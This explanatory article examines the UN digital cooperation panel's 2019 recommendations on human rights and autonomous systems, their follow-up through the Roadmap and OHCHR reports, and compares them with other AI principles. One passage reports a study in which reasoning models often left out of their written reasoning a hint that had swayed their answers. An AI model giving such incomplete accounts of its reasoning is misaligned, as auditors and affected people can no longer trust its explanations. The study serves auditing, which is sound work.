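# The UN Digital Cooperation Panel's 2019 recommendations on human rights, human agency and autonomous systems

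## The panel and what it recommended

António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, set up the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018 as a temporary advisory group. It examined how governments, companies, civil society and technical bodies work together on the social, ethical, legal and economic effects of digital technology. Its leaders were Melinda Gates, then co-chair of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, and Jack Ma, then executive chairman of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. The panel gave Guterres its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, on 10 June 2019.

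The report makes eleven recommendations in five groups: an inclusive digital economy and society; human and institutional capacity; human rights and human agency; trust, security and stability; and global digital cooperation. The three recommendations relevant here, 3A, 3B and 3C, are in the third group.

None of the recommendations had legal force. The panel's terms of reference, reprinted in the Internet Governance Forum's *Report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019), describe the report as an "independent contribution to the broader public debate". No state negotiated it or voted on it. The closing chapter, the United Nations' *Recommendations*, opens with the caveat that "not all Panel members were supportive of all recommendations", although the panel endorsed the report as a whole. The chapter's commentary mentions divergent views on digital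 identity systems but no dissent on 3A, 3B or 3C, so a reader cannot tell whether every member agreed with those three or whether the panel left objections out.

### Who sat on the panel

The panel had 20 members, including its chairs. Among them were ministers from the United Arab Emirates, Norway, Botswana and Switzerland, the economist Jean Tirole, Vinton Cerf of Google, Kira Radinsky of eBay, and Nanjira Sambuli of the World Wide Web Foundation. All served in a personal capacity, "not as representatives of their respective institutions", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2018). Their membership therefore did not commit their governments or employers to anything.

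In a 2019 commentary on the website of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network, the writer worried about the panel's balance because its chairs came from "the corporate and philanthropic sides of Big IT" and most other members were "digital insiders". The same writer had initially welcomed the panel. Debate over internet governance had made little progress since the UN's World Summit on the Information Society in 2003 and 2005, and the writer thought a small group of people speaking for themselves, many of them new to the debate, might think more freely than negotiators could. "Digital cooperation" was also a broader subject than the internet. The two views are compatible, because members could be new to UN diplomacy and still have long experience in the technology business.

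The panel tried to make up for its size by consulting widely. According to its annexes, the panel and its secretariat engaged with over 4,000 people from 104 states and received 167 written submissions. Of the roughly 1,200 core participants it analysed, 39% came from North America or Europe, 8% came from Latin America and the Caribbean, and 40% were women. The panel conceded that it "did not wholly avoid a skew towards male and Western voices". Only 3% of these participants were under 30, which is probably more awkward because the recommendations single out the safety of children.

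### The wording of 3A, 3B and 3C

In Recommendation 3A, starting from the premise that human rights "apply fully in the digital world", the panel urged the Secretary-General to begin "an agencies-wide review", across the UN's many separate bodies, of how existing human rights agreements and standards apply to new digital technologies. It also asked that civil society, governments, companies and the public be able to submit their views in "a proactive and transparent process". The panel did not call for a new treaty or a new right in 3A, and it set no deadline.

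In Recommendation 3B, the panel cited "growing threats to human rights and safety, including those of children" and called on social media companies to "work with" human rights experts, governments and civil society groups, both local and international. The aim is for the companies to "fully understand and respond to concerns" about existing or potential violations.

Recommendation 3C, the longest, has four sentences and deals with what the panel called "autonomous intelligent systems". The report does not define the term, but in context it covers software or machines that reach decisions without a person making each one.

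- Designers should build such systems so that people can explain the systems' decisions and so that humans are "accountable for their use".
- Audits and certification schemes should monitor whether AI systems comply with "engineering and ethical standards". The standards themselves should come out of both multilateral work, which is work between governments, and multi-stakeholder work, which also brings in companies, civil society and technical experts.
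- "Life and death decisions should not be delegated to machines."
- Many parties should cooperate to "think through" how to design and apply these standards, and principles such as transparency and non-bias, "in different social settings".

The verbs matter because the recommendations are not binding. The panel used "urge" for the Secretary-General and "call on" for the social media companies, but 3C opens with "We believe" and names no addressee. A developer, a hospital buying software and a national regulator could each conclude that one of the others was responsible for acting on it. 3C's second sentence also assumes that standards exist without naming any, so an auditor in 2019 could not have checked a system against it.

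The formal text is also narrower than the argument that leads up to it. In chapter 3 the panel wrote that people should use these systems with "extreme caution" for decisions affecting someone's "social or economic opportunities or rights", and that individuals should have "meaningful opportunity to appeal". Neither demand is in 3C. Suppose a bank's software turns down an applicant for a home loan, one of the panel's own examples. Under 3C the bank should be able to explain the refusal, somebody should be accountable for the software, and an auditor should have looked at it. Even then, the applicant might not have the opportunity to appeal that the panel called for in chapter 3.

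### What "human agency" means here

The phrase "human agency" appears in the heading above the three recommendations but not in the recommendations themselves, and the panel never defined it. It can reasonably be taken to mean people's capacity to make and act on their own choices. That reading fits the chapter 3 passage headed "Human dignity, agency and choice", where the panel raised two somewhat different worries.

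One worry is manipulation. The panel wrote that algorithms are "increasingly sophisticated at manipulating our choices", for instance to keep people looking at a screen. The person still chooses, but somebody else has influenced the choice. The other worry is that people delegate more and more decisions to machines, "from how to get to work to what to eat for dinner". The panel did not think this bad in itself, since it can free up time for things people care about more. It becomes a problem when the decision is serious, or when the person it affects never agreed to let a machine make it.

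Agency in this sense belongs to people. It is easy to confuse with a machine's autonomy, which is the extent to which a system runs without a person deciding each step. A more autonomous system does not necessarily leave people with less agency. A navigation app plans an entire route unaided, but the driver can still ignore it. A video feed is in one respect less autonomous, because the viewer chooses every click, but a ranking tuned to catch people when they are tired can still weaken their control over how they spend their evening.

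Accountability is a separate question of who must answer for a system's use and can be made to put harm right. A lender could take full responsibility for every refusal and pay for every error, yet still give applicants no say in how the software judges them.

Recommendation 3C addresses delegation much better than manipulation. Engineers may be able to explain how an attention-maximising feed ranks its videos, a named company runs the feed, and an auditor could certify that it meets a standard. Unless that standard forbids manipulation, the feed satisfies 3C without making the viewer any freer. Recommendation 3B might apply if somebody showed that the manipulation violated a human right, but the panel did not draw that connection in the recommendation.

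### From the report to the Roadmap

After the panel reported, Guterres's Special Adviser for the UN's 75th anniversary ran a follow-up process that lasted about a year. According to the United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), the UN contacted its member states and over 300 organisations, and more than 100 replied. An interim summary from the follow-up team, the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, reports that over 400 stakeholders had been contacted and more than eighty had replied in writing. The contact figures differ, perhaps because the *Road map*'s figure of 300 excludes member states.

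The team then set up expert round tables by subject. Each was led by a few "champions" and included a wider group of "key constituents". The round tables were due to hold their first virtual meetings in December 2019, and were asked to agree on a goal achievable by the General Assembly's 75th session in 2020, with milestones for reaching it. The annex to the designed edition of the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* lists the participants. South Korea, the European Union, the digital rights group Access Now and the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) championed the human rights table, which covered both 3A and 3B. The champions of the AI table, which covered 3C, included Finland, France, UNESCO and the non-profit Future of Life Institute. OpenAI and DeepMind were among its key constituents.

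These roundtables could add ideas of their own. The AI champions recommended a multi-stakeholder advisory body on global AI cooperation, as the Future of Life Institute's *Enhancing multilateral engagement in the governance of AI* recounts, and Guterres took up the proposal. The UN formed the body in October 2023, and the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) traces it to the Roadmap. Recommendation 3C did not call for such a body, so the follow-up deserves more credit for it than the panel does.

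The Roadmap is UN document A/74/821, a report from the Secretary-General to the General Assembly. It is dated 29 May 2020, and Guterres issued it on 11 June, according to the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* web page. It describes the current situation on each of the panel's recommendations in turn and ends with a list of intended actions. Guterres could start some of these himself, such as the guidance on human rights due diligence that he promised from OHCHR in answer to 3A. For actions by governments and companies, he could only urge them to act. On 3C, he proposed that the advisory body might also be a place to exchange views on AI standards, and he endorsed the sentence about life and death decisions.

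The Roadmap's footnotes reproduce the formal recommendations almost word for word, which made the gap between 3C and chapter 3 matter more. Chapter 3's "extreme caution" and opportunity to appeal are missing from both the footnote and Guterres's answer to 3C.

### 3B and the social media companies

The panel made Recommendation 3B in response to recent disasters, citing the live streaming of mass shootings in New Zealand and the incitement of violence against an ethnic minority in Myanmar. It judged that companies had "often reacted slowly and inadequately" when they learned that others were using their technology to undermine human rights.

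Against that background, "work with" is a mild request, because a company can meet experts for years without changing anything. "Respond" adds a little, though a press statement would count as a response. In chapter 3 the panel described the recommendation in firmer terms, saying that companies should set up procedures, hire staff and improve how they deal with civil society groups and human rights defenders, so as to "prevent or quickly redress violations". The formal text of 3B does not mention procedures, staff or redress.

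If posts on a platform are stirring up attacks on a minority in a language that hardly any of its moderators can read, the company should, under the chapter 3 version, hire people who read the language and have a procedure for acting on what they find. Under the formal version, it should be in contact with local groups and take their concerns seriously. One interviewee told the panel that companies can struggle to grasp local context quickly enough in a fast-moving conflict, and may welcome outside help in assessing what local people report. Contact could therefore help the company understand the posts, but would not ensure that it removes them.

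The panel could have used a firmer standard, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect human rights and provide remedies. Businesses have a responsibility to respect those rights, which includes evaluating risks and assessing the impact of what they do. The principles are not binding either, but companies are expected to look for harm before anyone complains, whereas 3B starts from "concerns". The panel discussed the principles in chapter 3 and said companies needed clearer guidance on what the principles require of digital technology, but it left them out of the recommendation.

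*Main conclusions of EuroDIG's stakeholder consultation* (Carvell, 2019) reports that European respondents widely supported Recommendation 3B, provided that safeguards protected freedom of expression when companies moderate content. Governments were more divided. The follow-up team's United Nations summary describes a split between states that want to monitor content and states that treat free speech as the only reference point. It also describes a fear that international standards on content would help governments that want more censorship.

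In the Roadmap, Guterres seems to have tried to avoid siding with either camp. He asked member states and businesses to advocate "transparent and accountable content governance frameworks", meaning open rules for what may stay online and who decides. These should protect free expression and the most vulnerable users without giving platforms a reason to delete too much. He called the Guiding Principles "a useful tool" for closing gaps in protection. He went beyond 3B by writing that the way social media platforms finance themselves encourages the collection of personal data and that changes to this model "will need to be considered". He also went beyond it by calling on technology leaders to take "clear, company-specific actions" on privacy and other human rights.

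It is hard to establish how far companies did what 3B asked, because the panel set no date, reporting duty or measure of success. The participant list of the human rights round table includes Facebook, Google and Microsoft, as well as Amnesty International and the Myanmar Centre for Responsible Business. That is roughly the kind of cooperation 3B describes, though the result was advice for a UN document. Civil society's side of the partnership has since become weaker. The Internet Governance Forum's *Digital Rights in Partnership* (2025), the report of a session that Peggy Hicks of OHCHR moderated, describes donors cutting their funding for civil society as their attention shifts to national security. It says the cuts most affect groups outside the rich countries that already had too little money. Those groups are often the ones that know the languages the posts are written in.

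## The proposed review of how human rights apply to digital technology

The panel began its case for Recommendation 3A by noting that the main human rights documents, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and several treaties, predate "the age of digital interdependence". The argument appears in chapter 3, reproduced in the Internet Governance Forum's *Human Rights and Human Agency*. The rights in these documents still apply, but a general right is not specific enough for an official to know what to do with a particular piece of software. The panel wanted the agencies-wide review to settle such questions.

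Few governments would publicly dispute the premises. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states elected by the General Assembly, has affirmed since 2012 that people have the same rights online as offline. It is less obvious that unclear rules are the main problem, or that a review is the right way to clarify them.

### Missing, unclear and unenforced rules

Digital technology can leave people unprotected because no rule exists, because the existing rule is unclear, or because a clear rule is not enforced. A review of existing standards mainly helps with unclear rules. It can reveal that a rule is missing, but states would still have to write one, and enforcing a rule takes a court, a regulator or a budget.

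A Dutch case involves all three problems. The System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined public bodies' records on matters such as work, benefits, tax, housing and debt, and used a risk model to flag people for possible fraud investigation. Officials used it in poorer neighbourhoods. The state did not publish the model and had no duty to tell people individually that SyRI had flagged them. Civil society groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The government did not appeal.

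The basic right already existed, since Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights dates from 1950. But the court read it in the light of modern EU data protection principles, so a judge in a country without a data protection law might have had less law to rely on.

Until the court ruled, it was unclear what Article 8 required of SyRI. The state argued that the law contained enough safeguards, and the two sides disagreed about what kind of software SyRI was. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but reasoned that a state introducing new technology has a special responsibility to balance the benefits against the intrusion into private life. The law failed because outsiders could not verify how the system worked, including whether it was biased against poorer people or immigrants.

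Enforcement was slow as well. The SyRI rules had been in force since 2014, and people who do not know a system has flagged them are unlikely to sue. The ruling also did not automatically stop similar systems elsewhere.

A UN review could have helped officials who wanted to comply but did not know how, though it could not have shut SyRI down. It could also have reached countries where nobody can bring a case like the one against SyRI, because Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects privacy in similar terms. The panel's argument is therefore reasonable where the rules are unclear, but a government that benefits from the uncertainty has little reason to act on a review's findings.

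### The Secretary-General's answer

In the UN's 2020 Roadmap, Guterres agreed with much of the panel's diagnosis. He wrote that "greater efforts are needed" to develop guidance on how human rights standards apply in the digital age, and that constantly changing technology might create "protection gaps". He pointed to the Human Rights Council and other UN human rights bodies already working on the subject, but did not announce a review. The UN-wide mapping he promised elsewhere in the Roadmap concerned the organisation's own technology and digital departments and whether to merge or strengthen them.

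The new task the Secretary-General set under this heading was OHCHR guidance on human rights due diligence, the continuing process of finding, preventing and answering for harm to human rights. The fourth draft, OHCHR's *UN Secretary-General's Guidance on Human Rights Due Diligence for Digital Technology Use* (2023), dates from June 2023, and the final version was endorsed within the UN in 2024. The guidance took so long partly because the UN was reworking a related policy at the same time. At the Internet Governance Forum's *Technology and Human Rights Due Diligence at the UN* (2022) session, OHCHR staff explained that the related policy covered UN support to non-UN security forces, and that the new guidance would build on a broader version of it.

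The guidance applies to every UN entity and to the whole life of a technology, from its conception to its disposal. An entity should

- make human rights risk part of its ordinary management;
- identify and assess possible harm;
- act on what it finds;
- track whether the action works;
- communicate what it has done.

The final version keeps these five components and adds attention to gender and inclusion, according to the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) web page *Human rights due diligence*.

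How an entity should act depends on its part in the harm. OHCHR's draft distinguished between causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it through another party. A UN agency that collects personal data without adequate protection may cause a violation of privacy, which the agency itself should stop or prevent. If the agency buys devices from a factory that keeps migrant workers' passports, it may also become involved in the harm to those workers, but the factory remains responsible for its own conduct.

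Agencies may adopt OHCHR's guidance in phases and in ways that do not compromise their mandates. They need not report formally on what they do, so an outsider may find it hard to tell whether an agency has followed the guidance. Guterres also turned a question about how human rights apply everywhere into an instruction about the UN's own use of technology. The guidance applies to a refugee agency registering people by fingerprint, for example, but not to a national ministry running a system like SyRI.

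### The Human Rights Council's resolutions

The broader question went to the UN Human Rights Council, which adopted four resolutions on new digital technologies between 2019 and 2025. The second, resolution 47/23 (2021), is titled *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*. The 2023 and 2025 resolutions have the same title.

| Resolution | Adopted | Work requested |
|---|---|---|
| 41/11 | 11 July 2019 | A study by the Council's Advisory Committee, a group of independent experts |
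| 47/23 | 13 July 2021, by 44 votes to 0 | OHCHR consultations and reports on technical standards and on technology companies |
| 53/29 | 14 July 2023, without a vote | OHCHR's mapping report, and a further report on technology companies |
| 59/11 | 7 July 2025, without a vote | OHCHR's study of states' duties regarding AI |

China, Eritrea and Venezuela abstained in 2021. The first product was a 19-page report by the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee, *Possible impacts, opportunities and challenges of new and emerging digital technologies* (2021). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Questionnaire on new and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, which was probably part of that study, asks all stakeholders whether the existing human rights framework is "adequate" and, if not, what reforms it needs. These questions are close to what the panel wanted people to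 discuss.

Resolution 47/23 took up a narrower subject, technical standards, which are the specifications that let products work together. Engineers writing these standards can settle questions that affect privacy or access. The Council told OHCHR to seek input from states, UN agencies, standards bodies, companies, academics and civil society, among others. The result was OHCHR's *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023). Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, published its submission as *The relationship between human rights and technical standard-setting processes* (2023).

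### What OHCHR found in 2024

The mapping report, A/HRC/56/45, is the closest match to the review proposed in 3A. The Council asked OHCHR to map the work of OHCHR itself, the Council, the committees that monitor each human rights treaty, and the independent experts whom the Council appoints to investigate a theme or country. OHCHR grouped this work by subject, such as internet shutdowns, surveillance, discrimination and the role of business. It found at least 135 reports by the independent experts alone that discussed digitalisation, and warned that its survey was "not exhaustive". The report's text appears in the World Federation of United Nations Associations' *Human Rights and the new and emerging digital technologies* (2025), a study guide for its simulation of the UN.

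OHCHR judged that there was already enough material, but that UN human rights bodies work on overlapping topics without enough coordination and sometimes reach conflicting conclusions. Their documents are spread across several websites with poor search functions. Some of the advice is also too brief to use. For example, a UN committee may urge a state to regulate social media without explaining how to avoid the risks that such a law poses to free speech. Presenting the report in July 2024, OHCHR's Scott Campbell added that states and companies had no clear way to request detailed advice, according to the Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR's Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024).

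OHCHR recommended an advisory service for states and companies, a better-funded online library, and a coordination group for the independent experts. It also wanted forums on trade, intellectual property, technical standards and security to take human rights into account. This last request points to the limits of the mapping, since OHCHR had only to give "due consideration" to work outside the human rights system. A review across all agencies would have had the most new material to cover in those forums.

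### Whether the law itself has gaps

OHCHR also concluded that "any protection gaps result from gaps in implementation" rather than from a lack of established obligations. If that is right, the main task is to implement existing obligations.

Some scholars still want new rights. In 2017 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four, including a right to mental privacy, because they doubted that existing rights would adequately protect people from devices that read or alter brain activity. There is a similar case for a new treaty, because general rights give governments wide discretion over what counts as a violation, and a more specific text would narrow it.

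The usual reply is that general rights can be applied to new technology, as Article 8 was in the SyRI case. A treaty takes years to negotiate and binds only the states that join it. Negotiations could also give governments that dislike an existing right a chance to narrow it. In its 2023 submission on the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted the following year, OHCHR said the process should build on and strengthen existing documents.

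OHCHR's method could not really settle the dispute, because it sorted documents by topic and did not check whether a binding rule covered each of a list of harms. OHCHR was also assessing a system it belongs to. Its report also warned that overlapping initiatives could produce "ambiguity or lack of clarity", which sounds more like a problem of unclear rules than of unenforced ones. A year earlier, resolution 53/29 had stated that some uses of these technologies "may lack adequate regulation".

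Part of the disagreement is probably about national versus international law. Suppose a country has ratified the treaty that protects privacy but has no data protection statute. Its citizens would be right to say that a rule is missing, and an international lawyer would be right to say that the obligation exists and the state has failed to implement it. Similarly, the Geneva Centre records that Costa Rica called in the 2024 debate for a moratorium on spyware until human rights safeguards were in place. The moratorium would be a new restriction to protect rights that people already had.

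For the same reason, OHCHR's finding is a better argument against new rights than against new treaties. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, sets out what states must do to make existing human rights effective when they or companies use AI, and was not intended to create new ones.

### States' duties in the 2026 study

OHCHR returned to the problem of unclear rules in its next major study, A/HRC/62/33, published on 18 June 2026. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary, *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the study started from the premise that states' own obligations regarding AI had received comparatively little attention and urgently needed clarifying. This suggests that implementation was not the only problem.

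The study is a legal analysis. OHCHR treated due diligence as a duty of states, although discussions of it in technology usually concern companies. Juan García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age* explains that OHCHR traced this duty to much older disputes. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, Canada was held responsible for fumes that crossed into the United States. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. In such cases, a state can be at fault for a danger it did not create if it knew or should have known about it. OHCHR applied the same reasoning to AI. Researchers have already documented biased and mistaken automated decisions, so a government can no longer plausibly claim to be surprised by them.

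OHCHR identified several features of AI that make the duty harder to fulfil. The systems are opaque and depend on large amounts of personal data. A small error rate can quickly affect a whole population. The supply chain may also run through several countries, so no single state oversees all of it. OHCHR argued that states should take more care because of these difficulties.

OHCHR's recommendations are much more specific than anything in 3A. States should assess an AI system's effects on human rights throughout its life, publish the assessments and keep public registers of the AI that government bodies use, according to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary from a civil society project on digital policy. People should be able to contest a decision made with AI and have a human review it. Governments often buy AI from private companies, so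 their purchasing contracts should include human rights conditions. If a government cannot adequately reduce a system's risks, it should not use the system. OHCHR named welfare administration as one area where this might apply.

A ministry planning another SyRI would therefore have clear instructions to assess the system before using it, tell the public that it exists and let people challenge the results. OHCHR could not stop the ministry from ignoring them. García Salamanca criticises the study because it proposes no binding way to make unwilling states comply and ends by inviting them to use OHCHR's advisory service.

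OHCHR recommended that service in 2024. It works on request and with "voluntary resources", according to the United Nations' *Objective 3.2*, a page that tracks the Global Digital Compact. OHCHR has completed the first milestone, a side event about how the service could help. A state that wants to comply may get good advice if donors pay for it, but the service does not help people whose government doesn't request it.

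### Whether the UN carried out 3A

The panel asked Secretary-General Guterres to start the review, but he did not. He commissioned the due diligence guidance, while the Human Rights Council requested the mapping report and the 2026 study. He also submitted a report on new technologies to the Council (A/HRC/43/29), but it centred on economic, social and cultural rights.

The work also did not include a review, across all UN agencies, of how human rights apply to digital technology. The guidance covers all the agencies but only their own use of technology, and the mapping report, which addresses the wider question, surveys only the human rights bodies.

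Public participation was better, though uneven. OHCHR consulted outsiders on the guidance and took written submissions for its report on technical standards. For the mapping report, the Council specified only that OHCHR work "in consultation with States".

On a strict reading, the UN did not carry out 3A. It did cover much of the same ground in separate pieces of work, and the 2026 study probably gives governments more usable answers about AI than a single review in 2020 would have. The panel deserves some credit for the due diligence guidance, because Guterres ordered it in his reply to the panel. Its influence on the Council is harder to establish, because the Council adopted resolution 41/11 only a month after the panel reported, and the resolutions of 2021 and 2023 cite the Roadmap but not the panel.

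## Explanation, accountability and audits, compared with other AI principles of 2019

Apart from its sentence on life and death decisions, Recommendation 3C makes three demands of autonomous intelligent systems: explanation, accountability, and audits with certification. The panel defined none of these terms. Accountability, again, means that somebody must answer for a system's use and put harm right. Reasonable working definitions of the others are:

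- **Explainability** is the property of a system whose decisions somebody can account for in terms a person can understand and check.
- An **audit** is an examination of a system or its developer against stated criteria. **Certification** is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system or organisation meets a standard.

### A refused home loan

Suppose a bank scores applicants for home loans with a simple formula and lends to anyone who scores at least 5:

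score = 2 × (income in tens of thousands) − 3 × (missed payments)

An applicant with an income of 40,000 and two missed payments scores 8 − 6 = 2, so the bank refuses her a loan. With only one missed payment, she would score 8 − 3 = 5 and get the loan.

This is about as explainable as a decision can be. The bank can tell her that one fewer missed payment, or an income of 55,000, would have changed the result, and she can check the arithmetic. If the bank recorded an on-time payment as missed, she knows what to dispute.

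She still doesn't know whether the rule is fair. The formula treats each missed payment as equal to 15,000 of income, and the arithmetic doesn't justify that. Someone who earns 100,000 can miss five payments and still pass, since 20 − 15 = 5. She would probably object to that, but she wouldn't learn about it from an explanation of her own case.

Responsibility for a bad refusal depends on what went wrong. The developer chose the weights 2 and 3. Somebody, perhaps at another company, chose the payment records, which may be out of date. The bank deployed the software and set the pass mark. The panel's phrase "accountable for their use" most naturally refers to the bank, but the bank may have no power to correct another company's records. Even with a perfect explanation, the applicant could find that the developer, the bank and whoever chose the records each send her to the other two.

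An auditor would recalculate a sample of past decisions to see whether the live software uses this formula, and compare the payment records with their original sources. The auditor would also check whether high scorers repay more reliably than low scorers, which is difficult because the bank never finds out how the people it refused would have repaid. Finally, the auditor would compare refusal rates between groups of applicants, but would need a standard for how large a difference is acceptable, which 3C does not provide.

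A bank can meet any one of the demands for explanation, accountability and audits without meeting the other two. It could publish its scoring formula while its contracts leave nobody liable and no outsider checks the software. It could accept a legal duty to compensate everyone it wrongly refuses while keeping the formula secret and unaudited. Or it could have an auditor certify a secret score as accurate while giving applicants no reasons and disclaiming all liability.

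IEEE, the engineers' professional association, does not treat the demands as separable. Its guide *Ethically Aligned Design*, first published in full in 2019, states that accountability is "not possible without transparency". Many people build and run these systems, so if nobody can see how a system works, nobody can work out who was at fault. This is a good argument about blame, but it is weaker against a rule that makes the bank pay whatever the cause, because such a rule does not require anyone to find the fault. The applicant would need to know that the bank's software had refused her and be able to show that the refusal was wrong, but neither requires an account of the software's reasoning. IEEE also recommends transparency about ownership, through registers that let people find out who is legally responsible for a system.

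### When the system is a neural network

Anyone can read a formula with two inputs. A large neural network can contain billions of numbers adjusted by an automatic training process, and usually no single part of it corresponds to a rule like "subtract three for each missed payment". The bank can still rerun the applicant's file with one missed payment removed and see whether the answer changes. This gives her useful advice, but it doesn't show how the network reached its decision.

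If the network is a language model, the bank can also prompt it for reasons. It will usually generate reasons that sound sensible, but these are further output from the same network and may not match the computation behind the decision.

Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured the mismatch in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave multiple-choice questions to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked each question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged this. They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of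 these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models acknowledged it less often on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not seem to explain the omissions.

The hints were artificial and both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The method is still useful to an auditor, who could submit the same loan file twice, changing only the postcode. If the decision changes and the stated reasons never mention the postcode, those reasons are at best incomplete, which someone reading refusals one at a time could not detect.

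A bank can offer explanations without an audit, but it may take an audit to find out whether they are true. Under Recommendation 3C, people should be able to explain decisions, but the recommendation includes no requirement that the explanation match the computation, so on a loose reading a fluent but false explanation would be enough.

### How 3C compares with five other documents

In the three months before the panel reported, five other bodies published AI principles. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published the set backed by the most governments, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* reports that 42 countries signed it on 22 May, including the United States, but that China and some EU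 members did not.

On 9 June, a day before the panel's report, ministers of the G20, a group of large economies that does include China, adopted the same principles almost word for word (G20, 2019). They said the G20 "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" the accompanying advice to governments. The advice closest to the standards in 3C is to promote technical standards that many kinds of organisation agree on.

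A group of independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the EU document, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). A team under Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences drafted the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, released in late May 2019. The fifth document is IEEE's guide. The table covers only its eight general principles and the recommendations under them.

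| | 3C | OECD and G20 | EU expert group | IEEE | Beijing Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | People can explain the system's decisions | Affected people can understand the outcome | Yes, to a degree that depends on the stakes | The basis of a decision is always discoverable | Developers should improve explainability |
| Accountability | Humans are accountable for use | "AI actors" are accountable for proper functioning, according to their roles | Mechanisms for responsibility before and after deployment | Systems provide a clear rationale; registers show who is legally responsible | Developers should make systems more accountable |
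| Audit or certification | Both | Neither, but decisions should be traceable | Independent audits where fundamental rights are at stake; certification as an option | Testable levels of transparency; information for certifiers | Systems should be more auditable; no certification |
| Appeal | No | Yes, people can challenge an outcome | Yes, people can contest decisions and seek redress | No | No, but users should have ways to revoke data and services |
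| Lethal decisions | Not for machines | Not mentioned | Support for a negotiated ban on autonomous lethal weapons | Not mentioned | No specific rule; AI should not harm people |
| Author and legal status | UN advisory panel; not binding | Governments; not binding | Experts appointed by the Commission; voluntary | Professional association; voluntary | Research institute, with endorsements from universities; voluntary |

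All five documents cover explanation and accountability, so 3C added little on either. It stands out more on audits, which the expert-written documents mention in some form but the texts that governments adopted do not. Only the panel and the EU experts dealt directly with lethal decisions, a subject that was awkward even for experts. Agence Europe's *Prudent guidelines on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* lists lethal weapons and the degree of explanation among the most controversial questions about the EU draft. IEEE's guide had a chapter on autonomous weapons in an earlier draft but not in the 2019 edition.

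The OECD text would help the loan applicant more than 3C in one respect. It would give her plain information on "the factors, and the logic" behind the refusal so that she could challenge it, whereas 3C gives her no appeal. But the OECD asks only for information "appropriate to the context, and consistent with the state of art", so a bank with an opaque neural network could reply that the state of the art does not allow a better explanation. 3C has no such qualification, although the panel never said who had to comply with it.

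The Beijing principles are weak evidence of what the Chinese government thought. China's State Council neither wrote nor endorsed them, according to TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), though the science ministry backs the institute that released them and probably approved the text. The G20 statement, which China joined, is better evidence, and it commits China to less on audits than the Beijing drafters had proposed two weeks earlier.

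### The "emerging global consensus"

The panel wrote of an "emerging global consensus" on AI principles. Two surveys from about the same time make it possible to check.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 AI ethics documents. They counted explainability as part of transparency, which appears in 73 of the documents, and accountability as part of responsibility, which appears in 60. No principle appears in all 84. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard University, in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), examined 36 prominent documents and found more agreement. Accountability appears in 97% of them, transparency and explainability in 94%, and fairness and non-discrimination in all 36.

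The figures differ partly because Fjeld and colleagues picked a smaller set of well-known documents and sorted them into broad themes. They counted a document that calls for audits under accountability even if it never says who must answer for harm. A study for the Council of Europe (2020) examined a larger collection of 116 documents and again found no principle common to all of them.

On this evidence the consensus was certainly emerging, at least on the names of the principles, but it was less clearly global. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues found. No African or South American country had issued one, and the list includes none from China, though the search probably came too early for the Beijing principles. The G20 statement brought in more countries in June 2019. In 2021 UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation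 on AI ethics, which supports the word "global" much better than anything the panel could have cited.

Support for audits was narrower. In the survey by Jobin and colleagues, data protection offices and non-profits were the main groups proposing them, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. The panel therefore sided with one part of the field when it put audits in 3C. Its failure to name an addressee was not unusual, since 13 of the 84 documents surveyed also specify no audience.

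### Whether shared principles hide disagreement

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt doubted that the agreement was worth much. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he argued that people can agree on a word such as "fairness" because it is vague, and that their political and moral disagreements return as soon as somebody has to apply it. Medicine also relies on broad principles, but doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have a long professional history and tested ways of putting principles into practice, and answer to courts and licensing bodies that can punish them. He argued that AI development lacked all of these.

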